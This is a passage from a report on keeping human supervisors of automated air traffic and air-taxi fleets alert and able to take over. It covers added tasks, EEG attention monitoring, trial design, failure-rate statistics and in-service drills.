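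Approving climbs and descents would be a sensible task to give back to controllers. At least one aircraft was climbing or descending in 33 of the 42 losses, so the controllers were asking for the flights the software handled worst. A controller could not approve each one in a sector with 60 aircraft, but the software could require approval only when traffic was light.

### Watch length, breaks and rotation

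The controllers in this simulation worked for an hour and then took a half-hour break, which requires three people for every two positions. Of the 42 losses, 12 happened in the second hour of the afternoon and 20 in the third, although the sectors averaged about 26 aircraft in both hours. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five, so the difference is only weak evidence that people or procedures got worse over the afternoon.

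Handovers between controllers may also carry some risk. The first ten and last three minutes of a controller's turn make up about 22% of an hour, but 31% of the losses occurred during those minutes.

Mackworth's clock test and the drone experiment with students suggest that turns at a monitoring position should last 30 to 45 minutes, but neither involved controllers supervising traffic software.

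EU rules require air traffic control providers to limit how long a controller works at a position without a break, but let each provider choose the limit. A provider could therefore set a shorter limit for a position that is mostly monitoring. An air taxi company whose supervisors are not controllers would have to set its own limit.

Rotation could give people relief without extra staff. Two controllers could swap places every half hour, with one controlling a sector and the other supervising a sector that software controls. Over an eight-hour day, they would swap 15 times, compared with three times if they swapped every two hours, the US limit in 1997. A handover briefing at Maastricht takes a minute or two, but the incoming controller needs longer to learn the traffic. If controllers make more mistakes while building up the picture, as the Canadian records may show, half-hour turns would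 keep both positions in their riskiest period.

An hour at each position, with the outgoing controller staying for the first few minutes, might be a better compromise. An employer would have to test it, because none of these studies compared controllers who rotate between active and monitoring work with controllers who stay in one position.

### What the person's share costs

The main objection to all of these remedies is that reserving work for a person means giving up capacity or safety that automation could provide. The NASA simulation supports the capacity objection, since nobody could separate 60 aircraft by hand. The safety objection also has some support, because mixed conflicts exist only when a person controls some of the flights.

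In De Rooij's second experiment, most flights covered about the same distance under human control as under software control. Across the 14 controllers, 560 flights were under human control in one run and software control in the other. The difference in distance was less than half a nautical mile for 433 of them (77%). Under human control, 109 flew at least half a nautical mile further and only 18 flew at least that much less. Some of the extra distance came from controllers steering around the software's late descents, so better software would have shortened the human-controlled routes too.

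The safety objection to leaving conflicts to a person is not persuasive for the automation in the NASA simulation, which had 42 losses of separation in 12 hours, or about one every 17 minutes across eight sectors. But the simulation used 2010 software. If a newer system detects conflicts far more reliably, leaving them to a person carries a greater safety risk, so designers should compare the person with the system actually available.

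The best answer to the concern about capacity is that controllers mostly need reserved work when there is capacity to spare. The NASA controllers were bored when they had little to do, and having a person handle some of the flights at those times sacrifices little capacity. During storms and heavy arrivals, they had plenty to do without reserved work. The software could therefore take over more flights as traffic builds. It should do so before the peak, starting with flights that are unlikely to conflict with others, so that the controller does not have to work out who controls what at the busiest moment.

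The benefits of reserved work are also partly unproven. Supporters expect it to preserve skill, but these simulations were too short to show that, lasting at most a few hours a day for a few days.

A fleet supervisor cannot fly half the air taxis by hand, so the real work available is mostly planning, such as choosing alternative landing sites and setting the order of arrivals. Some of this work would improve safety as well as attention, as the supervisor's phone call to East did in the closed-vertiport example.

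## Added tasks, prompts and attention monitoring

On a quiet night, a fleet supervisor may have no landing sites to choose and no arrivals to put in order. Some researchers have therefore tried adding tasks that the traffic doesn't require, such as steering fictional flights or answering questions. Others measure the supervisor's brain activity and eye movements, and hand back work when attention seems to drop. These methods may make a shift less boring, but there is much less evidence that they help the supervisor notice more faults or take over better, which a safety case also needs.

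### False threats in baggage screening

The idea of fictional flights comes from airport security. Screeners look at X-ray images of bags for hours and rarely see a weapon. Some airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or another banned item to the image of a real bag. The screener reports the item as usual and only then learns whether it was real. *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 study by Hofer and Schwaninger as evidence that frequent and varied false threats improve detection.

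Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, a review of vigilance research, gives a formula for the best criterion:

β = [P(N) ÷ P(S)] × [V(CR) + C(FA)] ÷ [V(H) + C(M)].

Here β is the strength of evidence a screener should require, measured as how many times more likely an image would be if the bag held a threat than if it were harmless. P(N) is the probability that a bag is harmless, and P(S) is the probability that it holds a threat. The other terms are the values of a correct rejection and a hit, and the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

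Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a threat, so that P(N) ÷ P(S) is 9,999. If projected threats raise the share to one in 100, the ratio falls to 99. A screener who adapts to this would need only about a hundredth as much evidence to report a bag, and should catch more threats but also raise more false alarms. Projected threats also give screeners feedback and remind them what real threats look like. Gawron lists both as ways to reduce the vigilance decrement.

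The method raises ethical problems. Screeners cannot opt out and do not know in advance which threats are false. Badea and colleagues cite Kim and Werbach's 2016 argument that adding games to work can be manipulative and cause needless stress, and add that repeated false threats may make people less sensitive to real ones. Gawron compares false signals to crying wolf and warns that they can mislead operators about the state of the system.

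This last danger is greater in air traffic. A screener can hold a bag until they learn that the gun was fake, but a supervisor who believes a fake conflict is real might change an actual aircraft's course.

### Fictional flights on a radar screen

Badea and colleagues avoided this danger by giving their fictional flights a distinctive colour and shape. Sixteen students and staff at Delft University of Technology supervised simulated traffic in a simplified Maastricht sector, where software controlled about 11 "real" aircraft at a time. Eight of them only supervised, while the other eight also steered about two fictional flights at a time and had to keep them clear of all other aircraft.

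Supervision lasted 67 minutes and included seven scripted anomalies. Four flights came too close to restricted airspace or entered it, two left the sector at the wrong point, and one pair of aircraft lost separation. Then the automation failed completely. The fictional flights disappeared, and participants controlled the remaining traffic by hand for 12 minutes.

Every participant found all seven anomalies, so the experiment cannot show whether fictional flights help people detect faults. They knew what kinds of anomaly to expect, and one or more occurred about every ten minutes. Most said that this helped keep them alert, but a supervisor who waits months for a fault would not have that help.

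Five of the eight people with fictional flights reported faults that were not there, compared with one of the eight without. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in eight. Most of the false reports concerned flights that turned late. Badea and colleagues suggest that the fictional flights made people watch more closely and notice borderline cases. The fictional flights may also have made people more willing to report anything odd. Because no one missed an anomaly, the data cannot separate the two explanations.

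People with fictional flights clicked the mouse at about the same rate before and after the failure, while the others clicked more afterwards. Badea and colleagues interpret this as a steadier transition to manual control. But people with flights to steer are bound to click more during supervision, so the measure mainly shows that they were busy. They did not control the traffic significantly better than the others after the failure, and both groups typically took the same time to acknowledge the failure alert.

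Participants with fictional flights reported more concentration and less boredom, but also more divided attention, and some found the flights distracting. The four who gave fictional flights lower priority reported the loss of separation sooner than the four who treated them like real ones. That comparison is too small to prove much, but it fits a 1979 experiment cited by Gawron, in which people took much longer to detect real signals on a simulated radar display when irrelevant ones were present.

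A false gun in baggage screening makes the screener practise the same search that finds a real one, whereas a fictional flight gives the supervisor practice in steering aircraft but not in spotting the software's mistakes. The main benefit of fictional flights may therefore be to preserve control skills, an effect that researchers cannot measure in a single session.

Badea and colleagues suggest using fictional flights in light traffic, such as at night, and letting people turn them off. A fleet supervisor could rehearse a vertiport closure with fictional air taxis, as long as these never reserved a real landing pad. The system would also have to prevent commands from going to the wrong aircraft. The Delft participants could not make this mistake, because they had no control over real flights until the automation failed.

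### Questions about the traffic

Questions can keep a supervisor's attention on the real traffic. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, tested a tool that displayed a yes-or-no question beside the radar screen about every 100 seconds and allowed 30 seconds to answer. Some questions were easy, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type, and others were harder, such as whether one aircraft had to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third. The tool also kept a running count of right and wrong answers.

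Eight students and staff at Delft supervised automated traffic running at twice normal speed, answering easier or harder questions as they watched. The automation failed after either 7 or 29 minutes, and they took manual control. One minute after the failure, they rated their workload lower if the questions had been harder. Workload differed least between watching and controlling when the watch had been long and the questions harder.

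Participants answered questions in every run, so the experiment compares harder questions with easier ones and cannot show that questions are better than no questions. Badea and colleagues cite it as evidence that questions reduce workload peaks, a claim the design does not support.

A smaller peak is also hard to interpret. Someone who understands the traffic should find a takeover less demanding, but so might someone who has not noticed how much needs doing. The manual control results do not show which explanation is correct, because nobody lost separation, and neither the number of commands nor the time with a conflict alert showing differed significantly between the two sets of questions.

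Participants took longer to answer the harder questions and guessed at some they found unclear. People who had experienced an early failure found the tool more useful but also more annoying, probably because they had trouble dividing their attention between the questions and the traffic. Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool may be too distracting for working controllers. It also gives no practice in control and does not explain what the automation is doing. They think it may be more useful in training, where questions could direct trainees to important information while the software demonstrates good control.

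An employer who wants to try asking supervisors questions during a shift should at least turn the questions off whenever an alert is active. The questions should also cover facts a supervisor would need in a takeover, such as which air taxis can still reach another vertiport. In the takeover time budget, each fact takes about six seconds to find, so a recent answer about the right aircraft could save a few seconds if it was still correct.

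### Engagement after weeks of practice

The Delft participants each worked through less than an hour and a half of test traffic. Pop and colleagues ran a much longer experiment, published in 2012, with 16 students at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The students trained for six weeks on an air traffic simulator and then completed four weeks of monitoring scenarios. They watched for failures of the technology that prevents conflicts in flow corridors, which are set routes for streams of aircraft. Some scenarios required more engagement than others.

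The students showed a significant vigilance decrement except after extended practice in the more engaging condition. This is the most encouraging result for added engagement because it concerns how well people monitor rather than how they feel. It also suggests that a one-day trial could miss the benefit, perhaps because an added activity competes with monitoring until people can do it with little thought. Over a longer period, though, supervisors might come to do it mechanically without taking in the traffic, and four weeks is too short to rule this out.

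*Countering the Vigilance Decrement* found that drivers of partly automated cars who sometimes did a task unrelated to driving lost less vigilance than those with a driving-related task or no extra task. It recommends infrequent, short breaks of this kind. If the result also applies to traffic supervisors, a few minutes away from the screen could help more than another question about aircraft, though a colleague would have to watch the traffic meanwhile.

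### The MINIMA feedback loop

Fictional flights and questions arrive whether or not the supervisor's attention has dropped. The European research project MINIMA built a system meant to add work only when needed. It measures vigilance with an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and works as follows:

1. Fifteen electrodes on the scalp record the EEG while the controller watches automated traffic.
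2. Software measures the strength of the signal in several frequency bands and combines these measurements into a vigilance score, averaged over 30 seconds.
3. Every five minutes, the software classifies the controller's recent vigilance as low or high.
4. If vigilance is low, the system reduces the automation and gives the controller more to do. If vigilance is high, it restores the automation.

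The score is a weighted sum,

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b,

where each f is the signal strength in one frequency band at certain electrodes, each w is a weight and b is a constant. The software sets the weights separately for each controller during a 15-minute calibration. A researcher asks two questions about the traffic in the first five minutes and none after that. The software treats the first five minutes as an example of high vigilance, with a score of 1, and the last five as an example of low vigilance, with a score of 0.

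Individual calibration is needed partly because brain signals do not change the same way in every setting. Ohneiser, Kraemer and colleagues tested 13 students on a simple reaction task and found that beta activity, a fast brain rhythm, decreased at the middle and back of the head as reactions slowed. In a later test with five controllers, beta activity at the front of the head seemed to increase as vigilance fell (Berberian, Kraemer and colleagues, 2018, *Evaluation Results*).

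When MINIMA reduces the automation, the controller has to accept each arriving flight by hand, resolve conflicts that the software would otherwise handle, cover a larger sector and answer questions about the traffic. The system also uses an eye tracker to highlight any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles (about 22 seconds at 250 knots) since the controller last looked at it.

### Higher vigilance scores, no better separation

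In November 2017, Italian controllers tried MINIMA in simulated traffic based on Munich airport. Each worked two 45-minute sessions, one with automation fixed at its highest level and one in which MINIMA could change the level. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, report that with MINIMA on, the average vigilance score rose from 0.42 to 0.51 and the share of time classified as low vigilance fell from 60% to 39%. They analysed 14 controllers, whereas Berberian and colleagues analysed 13 in their earlier report on the same trial.

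The score may have risen because the controllers had more to do. The software was calibrated to distinguish the start of a watch, when controllers were answering questions, from the end, when nothing was happening. Giving controllers work could make their EEG look more like it did at the start, even if they were no quicker to notice a fault.

Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with the system on, but this too may be a direct effect of the highlighting. The size of the improvement is unclear because Berberian and colleagues give average delays of 249 to 390, apparently in seconds, while Di Flumeri and colleagues give four to five seconds. The shorter delays match the earlier report's numbers for a different measure, eye fixations per second, so they are probably a mistake.

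The results for separation were less encouraging. Berberian and colleagues measured the total time arriving aircraft spent too close together as a share of the time in each condition.

| | Vigilance classified as low | Vigilance classified as high |
|---|---|---|
| Automation fixed | 11% | 3% |
| MINIMA on | 9% | 18% |

Separation was somewhat worse overall with MINIMA on, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.050). It was worst when the system was on and classified the controllers as vigilant, possibly because the system had left them more conflicts to resolve by hand.

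Berberian and colleagues advise treating these figures with great caution or leaving them out, because some controllers thought the simulator was ignoring their instructions and may have given fewer. That is a fair reason not to conclude that the system is dangerous, but it also means there is no evidence that the system improves safety. Di Flumeri and colleagues omit the separation figures and write that measuring performance was impossible, although they say in their abstract that performance measures confirmed the results.

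The trial also had no comparison in which the automation changed at random times. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge this and expect random changes would help less. Without that test, an employer cannot know whether the electrodes work better than a timer that hands back some work every 20 minutes. Four of the ten people who wrote the paper worked for BrainSigns, the company that patented the scoring method.

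### Predicting overload and detecting fatigue

Similar systems can also reduce a controller's work. In an earlier experiment with 12 student controllers, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues used brain signals to turn on automated support when workload was high (*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, 2016). The support came on mostly in demanding periods and lowered the students' workload.

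The European project CODA aims to act before a problem arises. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* describes a digital assistant that would predict traffic, assess a controller's stress and attention, and judge whether the controller could handle the predicted traffic. *Human Machine Performance Envelope. Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant evaluation* (Bonelli, 2026) explains that the system activates AI tools to support the controller if it expects a peak in workload.

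CODA's 2025 summary of its final tests reports that workload, stress and fatigue improved and that controllers gave positive feedback. It gives no figures for missed faults or takeovers. The project rates its system at the second of nine levels of technological maturity, so it is still far from use in a control room.

Two 2026 papers combine eye tracking with heart signals to detect fatigue in remote tower controllers, who watch an airport on screens instead of through a window. *Remote Tower Air Traffic Controller Multimodal Fatigue Detection* argues that self-ratings come too late and can interrupt the work. *Dual-Stream Fusion of Eye-Tracking and ECG Signals for Fatigue Detection* counts reduced vigilance and slower processing as part of fatigue. A well-rested supervisor can also stop paying attention, so a fatigue detector would not catch every lapse.

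*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, August 2026) reviews 34 studies of ways to measure or predict controllers' vigilance. Most had between 10 and 30 participants, and 12 used students or trainees. None covered urban air mobility. Aich and colleagues conclude that a substantial gap remains between laboratory results and tools that a control room could use.

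### False alarms and missed overload

In preliminary tests with five controllers, the MINIMA software correctly distinguished the start of a 20-minute watch from its end 82% of the time on average. This accuracy would produce many false alarms if low vigilance were uncommon. Suppose a supervisor spends six hours a day at the screen, so the software makes 72 five-minute checks, and vigilance is low in seven of them. If the software is right 82% of the time in both states, it will catch about six of the seven low periods. It will also wrongly flag about 12 of the other 65, so two of every three warnings will be false.

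How much false warnings matter depends on what a warning triggers. An unneeded question is a minor nuisance, but an employer could hardly send someone to relieve the supervisor 18 times a day. Supervisors would also probably start to ignore warnings that were usually wrong.

Confusing boredom with overload would be more serious, because a system that mistook overload for low vigilance would give an overloaded controller more work. Aich and colleagues found that current systems do not reliably distinguish a controller with too little to do from one with too much. A simple safeguard would be to check the traffic as well as the person, and never reduce automation when there are many aircraft or an active conflict.

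Highlighting neglected aircraft can also produce needless warnings. With 12 aircraft at 250 knots, a controller would have to look at a new one every 1.8 seconds to keep any from being highlighted, although most would be in no danger. A better rule would highlight only aircraft about to change altitude or pass close to another.

Even an accurate attention monitor could not replace an alert about the traffic. MINIMA checks vigilance every five minutes, but the two air taxis in the takeover example lose separation 82 seconds after the alert.

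### Surveillance at work

Aich and colleagues point out that air traffic logs do not show lapses of attention. Continuous monitoring could record them. Accident investigators might welcome this, but supervisors could reasonably fear that an employer would use recordings of their brain or eyes against them. *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* describes the inability to administer questionnaires covertly during live operations as a drawback, and contrasts them with eye, heart and skin measurements. Many workers would see covert measurement as a reason to refuse such a system.

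Added tasks also create records about individuals. Hofer and Schwaninger studied the use of projected threats to assess individual baggage screeners. An employer could likewise use a supervisor's wrong answers or poorly steered fictional flights in a performance review.

Such uses could also harm safety. Supervisors who feared a low score might move their eyes around the screen just to raise it, without thinking about what they saw. They might also be less willing to admit they were tired and ask for a break.

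The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act, but stress is harder to classify. An employer that relied on the safety exception would have little basis for using the resulting scores to decide pay or promotion.

A system like MINIMA uses only the last five minutes of data to adjust the automation, so it does not need a permanent record. An employer could delete older scores, keep managers from seeing the scores, and agree on these limits with staff before a trial.

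### Feeling engaged and performing better

People can feel more engaged without getting better at the job, so a trial has to measure both engagement and performance. A dash in the table marks an outcome outside the main aim of the research.

| Remedy | Detecting faults | Taking over | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| False threats in baggage | Better detection | — | Possible stress, no choice about taking part |
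| Fictional flights (Badea and colleagues) | No misses in either group, more people made false reports | Steadier activity, no better control | More concentration and less boredom, but distracting for some |
| Harder traffic questions (Kim and colleagues) | — | Smaller workload peak than with easier questions, no better control | Longer to answer, sometimes unclear |
| Required engagement (Pop and colleagues) | No significant decrement after extended practice | — | — |
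| Attention monitoring (MINIMA) | Earlier first look at new aircraft, missed faults not counted | No sudden failure tested, separation no better and possibly worse | No significant change in workload or mind-wandering |

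## Testing a supervisory role and checking it in service

An employer should test a supervisory role before the service opens and keep testing it afterwards, because habits, software and traffic all change.

### What each measure can miss

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation to ask questions. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed, they stop the simulation without warning, hide the display and ask participants what is happening and what will happen next. The Jacksonville controllers in the free flight experiment answered questions of this kind. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, covers 38 tools and recommends SAGAT as current best practice. A review by Endsley herself found that in 94% of the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, it detected the difference in awareness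 that the researchers expected. Critics have warned that her way of selecting results could overstate how well the scores predict performance.

SAGAT also interferes with a vigilance test. The recommended schedule is to freeze the screen every three to six minutes and ask 10 to 15 questions each time, which breaks up the long, quiet watch being tested. A researcher could leave the first 90 minutes of a two-hour watch undisturbed and freeze the screen only in the last half hour. Even then, only the first freeze would show the effect of the quiet period, so the trial would need more participants.

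The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks questions while the display stays on and times the answers, much as Willems and Truitt did by telephone. People can postpone a question until they are ready, so they tend to answer in calmer moments. SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies, and in six of 15 studies it worsened performance or workload. The questions may also keep a supervisor more alert than an ordinary shift would.

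The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks people to rate themselves afterwards. Its score is

understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention).

A quiet shift demands little attention, so a supervisor who has stopped following the traffic can still score well on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a self-rating questionnaire. Most studies have found no significant correlation between SART scores and answers to factual questions. The ratings are more useful alongside those answers, because comparing the two identifies supervisors who are confident but wrong.

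People use workload scales, such as NASA's Task Load Index, to rate things like mental demand and time pressure. A high rating can show that a takeover was overwhelming, but a low one may come from someone who overlooked much of the problem. Eye tracking shows where a person looked, which is at best evidence of the first level of awareness. Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT scores, four found a significant correlation.

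Awareness scores cannot replace a direct test of performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A trial should therefore count missed faults and false alarms. For each takeover, it should also record when the supervisor acknowledged the problem, when they sent the first correct command and how much separation was left. The time of the first correct command matters because a supervisor can respond quickly but send the wrong command.

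### A trial that resembles the job

Test participants should be people who will do the work, with the training they will have. Students are easier to recruit, but they lack a controller's habits and have not spent months watching software that hardly ever fails. Experienced controllers are also the wrong participants if the company plans to hire people with no background in air traffic control.

Each session should last as long as the longest watch the employer will allow. The accuracy of the students who oversaw drones in Florida declined after about 45 minutes. Willems and Truitt's sessions lasted half an hour and those in Janisch's last simulation lasted 15 minutes, so both were too short to show such a decline. Hart's four-hour sessions were long enough, but she studied boredom and distraction rather than missed software faults.

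Failures in a test should be rare, and participants should not know when they will happen or what they will look like. In the fictional flights experiment, anomalies were frequent and participants knew what kinds to expect. Sibley and colleagues came closer to real conditions, with only two mistakes in 40 minutes.

Some of the failures in a trial should have no written procedure. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 review of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of these incidents, and the crew had no checklist for more than 45% of those malfunctions. A trial made up only of rehearsed faults would leave out much of the work that companies keep a person to do.

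Tests should also include failures in which several aircraft need help for the same reason, such as a storm or a bad data feed. Published experiments mostly introduce faults one at a time or switch off the automation completely. For a shared failure, the test should record how long the last aircraft waited for help.

Finally, the trial needs a comparison. The same people could supervise similar traffic with and without a new display, with half starting on each version so that practice favours neither. A system that hands back work when attention drops also needs a condition in which it hands back work at random times, which the MINIMA trial lacked. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a promising way to compare teams by measuring them before, during and after a disturbance, but adds that such methods still need validation.

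### How many failures a trial needs

If supervisors miss one failure in 100, the chance that they catch n failures in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when n is 299. A trial therefore needs 299 failures and no misses to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the trial would need 2,995 failures and no misses.

In the fictional flights experiment by Badea and colleagues, each group of eight people caught all seven anomalies, which makes 56 successes. The highest miss rate consistent with that result is

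1 − 0.05^(1/56) = 0.052,

so it rules out only miss rates above about 5%. A role with a true miss rate of one in 25 could easily have produced the same perfect score.

Even the 5% figure holds only if the detections are independent, and they rarely are. Someone who spots one aircraft leaving at the wrong point will probably spot the next. A common correction divides the number of detections by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of failures per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results. If ρ is 0.2, the 56 successes count as about 25 independent ones, which rule out only miss rates above 11%. In the extreme case, where each person catches every failure or none, the trial has only eight independent observations and rules out only miss rates above 31%.

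Requiring a perfect score can also make a good role fail the test. If supervisors miss only one failure in 1,000 on average, they will still miss at least one of 299 about a quarter of the time. Allowing one miss raises the number of failures the trial must include to 473, but the same role would then pass 92% of the time. The employer has to choose the rule before the trial, because anyone can find a rule afterwards that fits the results.

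Comparing two designs takes even more data. If a new display cut the miss rate from 10% to 5%, a trial would need roughly 430 failures with each display to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Most of the small experiments on keeping people engaged had little chance of detecting an improvement of that size.

Testing takeover times requires fewer trials, because the automatic manoeuvre is usually there as a backup if the supervisor is late. If 59 independent takeovers all finish in the time available, the employer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of takeovers would.

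A trial needs many failures but has to keep them rare, so it takes a long time. At one failure per two-hour watch, 299 failures take 598 hours, or about 15 watches each for 20 supervisors. Several failures an hour would shorten the trial, but the supervisors would then expect trouble. Few companies will be able to prove a 1% miss rate before they start operating, so some of the evidence has to come from drills in service.

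### What regulators and researchers ask for

Aviation has no settled method for proving that a human role works. Aircraft safety assessments require analysts to describe how the crew will respond to each failure, but in a 2025 NASA paper, Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate those descriptions. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators asked the standards organisation SAE to work on the problem, and one of its subcommittees has begun drafting reports. Neogi and colleagues advise gathering new evidence when the division of work changes, because past experience with pilots no longer predicts how people will respond.

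EASA suggests that authorities could ask a company whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, whether the validation evidence covers edge cases, and how the company will detect misuse, incidents and declining performance after deployment. These are good questions, but they leave the company to decide how many missed failures are acceptable.

EASA (2024) gives guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on human-AI teaming for systems that make decisions under human oversight. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the proposed Issue 03, describes "remote oversight" of more advanced automation, where a person intervenes only after an alert. A trial of that role should also include failures that set off no alert, if only to show what happens when the person cannot help. In November 2025, EASA separately proposed detailed specifications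 for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for each area of aviation.

The FAA's *Research Plan to Investigate Highly Automated Vehicle (HAV) Human Factors Implications* (2021) sensibly recommends starting with tabletop methods, such as task analysis, before paying for simulations with real controllers. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) applied the HAIKU project's method for this early stage to an assistant that suggests the runway order to tower controllers. The design's owner, an AI developer, a human factors specialist and working users go through 160 questions together. They then diagram what the person and the software each do over time, and look for ways the sequence could fail.

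The tower review found problems that a designer could fix with little effort. If the connection between the assistant and the display failed, the controller would keep seeing an old sequence. A controller taking over the position during a change needed a briefing on it. Some participants in an earlier trial had missed the arrows that marked a new order. Each analysis typically took one to five days.

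The method relies on the team's judgement, however. One of its 160 questions is whether anyone has evaluated fatigue from sustained work with the assistant. The tower team answered "not applicable" because the job required no sustained performance, but that question might be the most important one for a fleet supervisor.

HAIKU, which ended in August 2025, also produced a provisional validation framework. According to its CORDIS listing, the framework contains success criteria, measures, instruments and test protocols, but the listing gives no pass marks. Teams without a human factors specialist can also use a process developed by the aviation project SafeTeam (2025) for choosing measures of how a digital assistant affects its users.

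### What to log in service

Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new roles in stages, starting with work such as firefighting and hurricane relief, where the public benefit justifies some unknown risk. An air taxi company could staff its operation the same way, starting with one aircraft per supervisor and adding another only after the results have stayed good.

They also point out that a missed check usually goes unnoticed when nothing else goes wrong. An incident log will therefore undercount misses. To find the rest, the company can run recorded traffic through separate software that looks for conflicts, route deviations and stale data, and then check whether the supervisor reacted to each one.

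For every alert, the system should record when it appeared, when the supervisor acknowledged it, what they did and how the alert was resolved. For every proposal from the software, it should record whether the supervisor accepted, changed or rejected it, and which information they opened first. It should also record the number of aircraft, the weather and the time since the supervisor's last break, because reviewers need this information to tell whether a supervisor was tired or busy.

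### Unannounced drills

Pigeau and colleagues mixed simulated aircraft into live traffic at NORAD, so drills at a working console are possible. An air taxi service would need strict safeguards to keep supervisors from turning real aircraft away from simulated ones. A drill could run like this:

1. A drill manager picks a random time and confirms that no alert is active. A second supervisor, who knows about the drill, watches the real traffic.
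2. The system adds a simulated air taxi far from any real one, and some minutes later the simulated aircraft leaves its cleared path.
3. The drill ends as soon as the supervisor reports the fault, before they send any command. If a real problem appears, the simulated aircraft vanishes at once.
4. If the supervisor reports nothing within a set time, the manager ends the drill and explains it.

This tests only whether the supervisor notices a problem. To test the rest of the takeover, the company can call a supervisor from the shift to a simulator without warning and present a storm or a failed data feed. Drills in heavy traffic also belong in the simulator, because they would be too risky at a live position.

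If 40 supervisors each do one console drill per month, the company will reach 299 drills in under eight months. Staff should know that drills happen, which will probably make them watch more closely. This is a benefit as long as the drills continue, but the results are weak evidence of how people would perform if the company stopped them.

### Signs of drift and when to redesign

Most warning signs also have a harmless explanation, so the company has to check before acting.

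| Sign | Worrying explanation | Harmless explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower acknowledgements | Supervisors are paying less attention | Traffic is heavier, or more alerts are trivial | Compare the same kind of alert at the same traffic level |
| Overrides fall to zero | Supervisors approve without checking | The software has improved | Put faulty proposals into simulator sessions |
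| Faster approvals | Approval has become a habit | Experience, or a clearer display | See whether supervisors still open the information they need |
| Others report faults first | Supervisors no longer follow the traffic | The display lacks the information | Replay the event and look for visible signs of the fault |

Small numbers can also be misleading. If supervisors average two overrides of the software a month, a month with none will happen by chance about one time in seven. Three such months in a row would happen by chance about one time in 400, and would justify an investigation.

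The limits should come from the safety case. In the takeover time budget for two air taxis, an average supervisor noticed the alert in 2.5 seconds and had 12 seconds to spare. Acknowledgements that take longer than about 14 seconds use up that margin, so a company relying on the budget should act well before its slowest supervisors take that long.

A company aiming for a 1% miss rate on drills might set the limit at four misses in 100 drills. If the true rate is still 1%, the company will reach that limit by chance about 2% of the time. If the rate has risen to 5%, the company will reach it about 74% of the time. Waiting for more drills would make the test more reliable but would leave a weak role in service for longer.

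The pattern of missed faults helps show what to change. More training or rest may help a person who misses several different faults, but when four people miss the same fault, the display or the division of work is the more likely cause, and retraining all 40 supervisors would probably not fix the problem.

Some findings should trigger a redesign even if they occur only once, such as a real event in which the responsible person lacked the authority, information or time to act, or a shared-failure drill in which the last aircraft waits longer than it safely can. While the company works on a fix, it can give each supervisor fewer aircraft or cancel some flights. A major software update, a new display or an extra aircraft per supervisor changes the job that the original trial tested, so the company should repeat the affected parts of the trial before relying on the old results.
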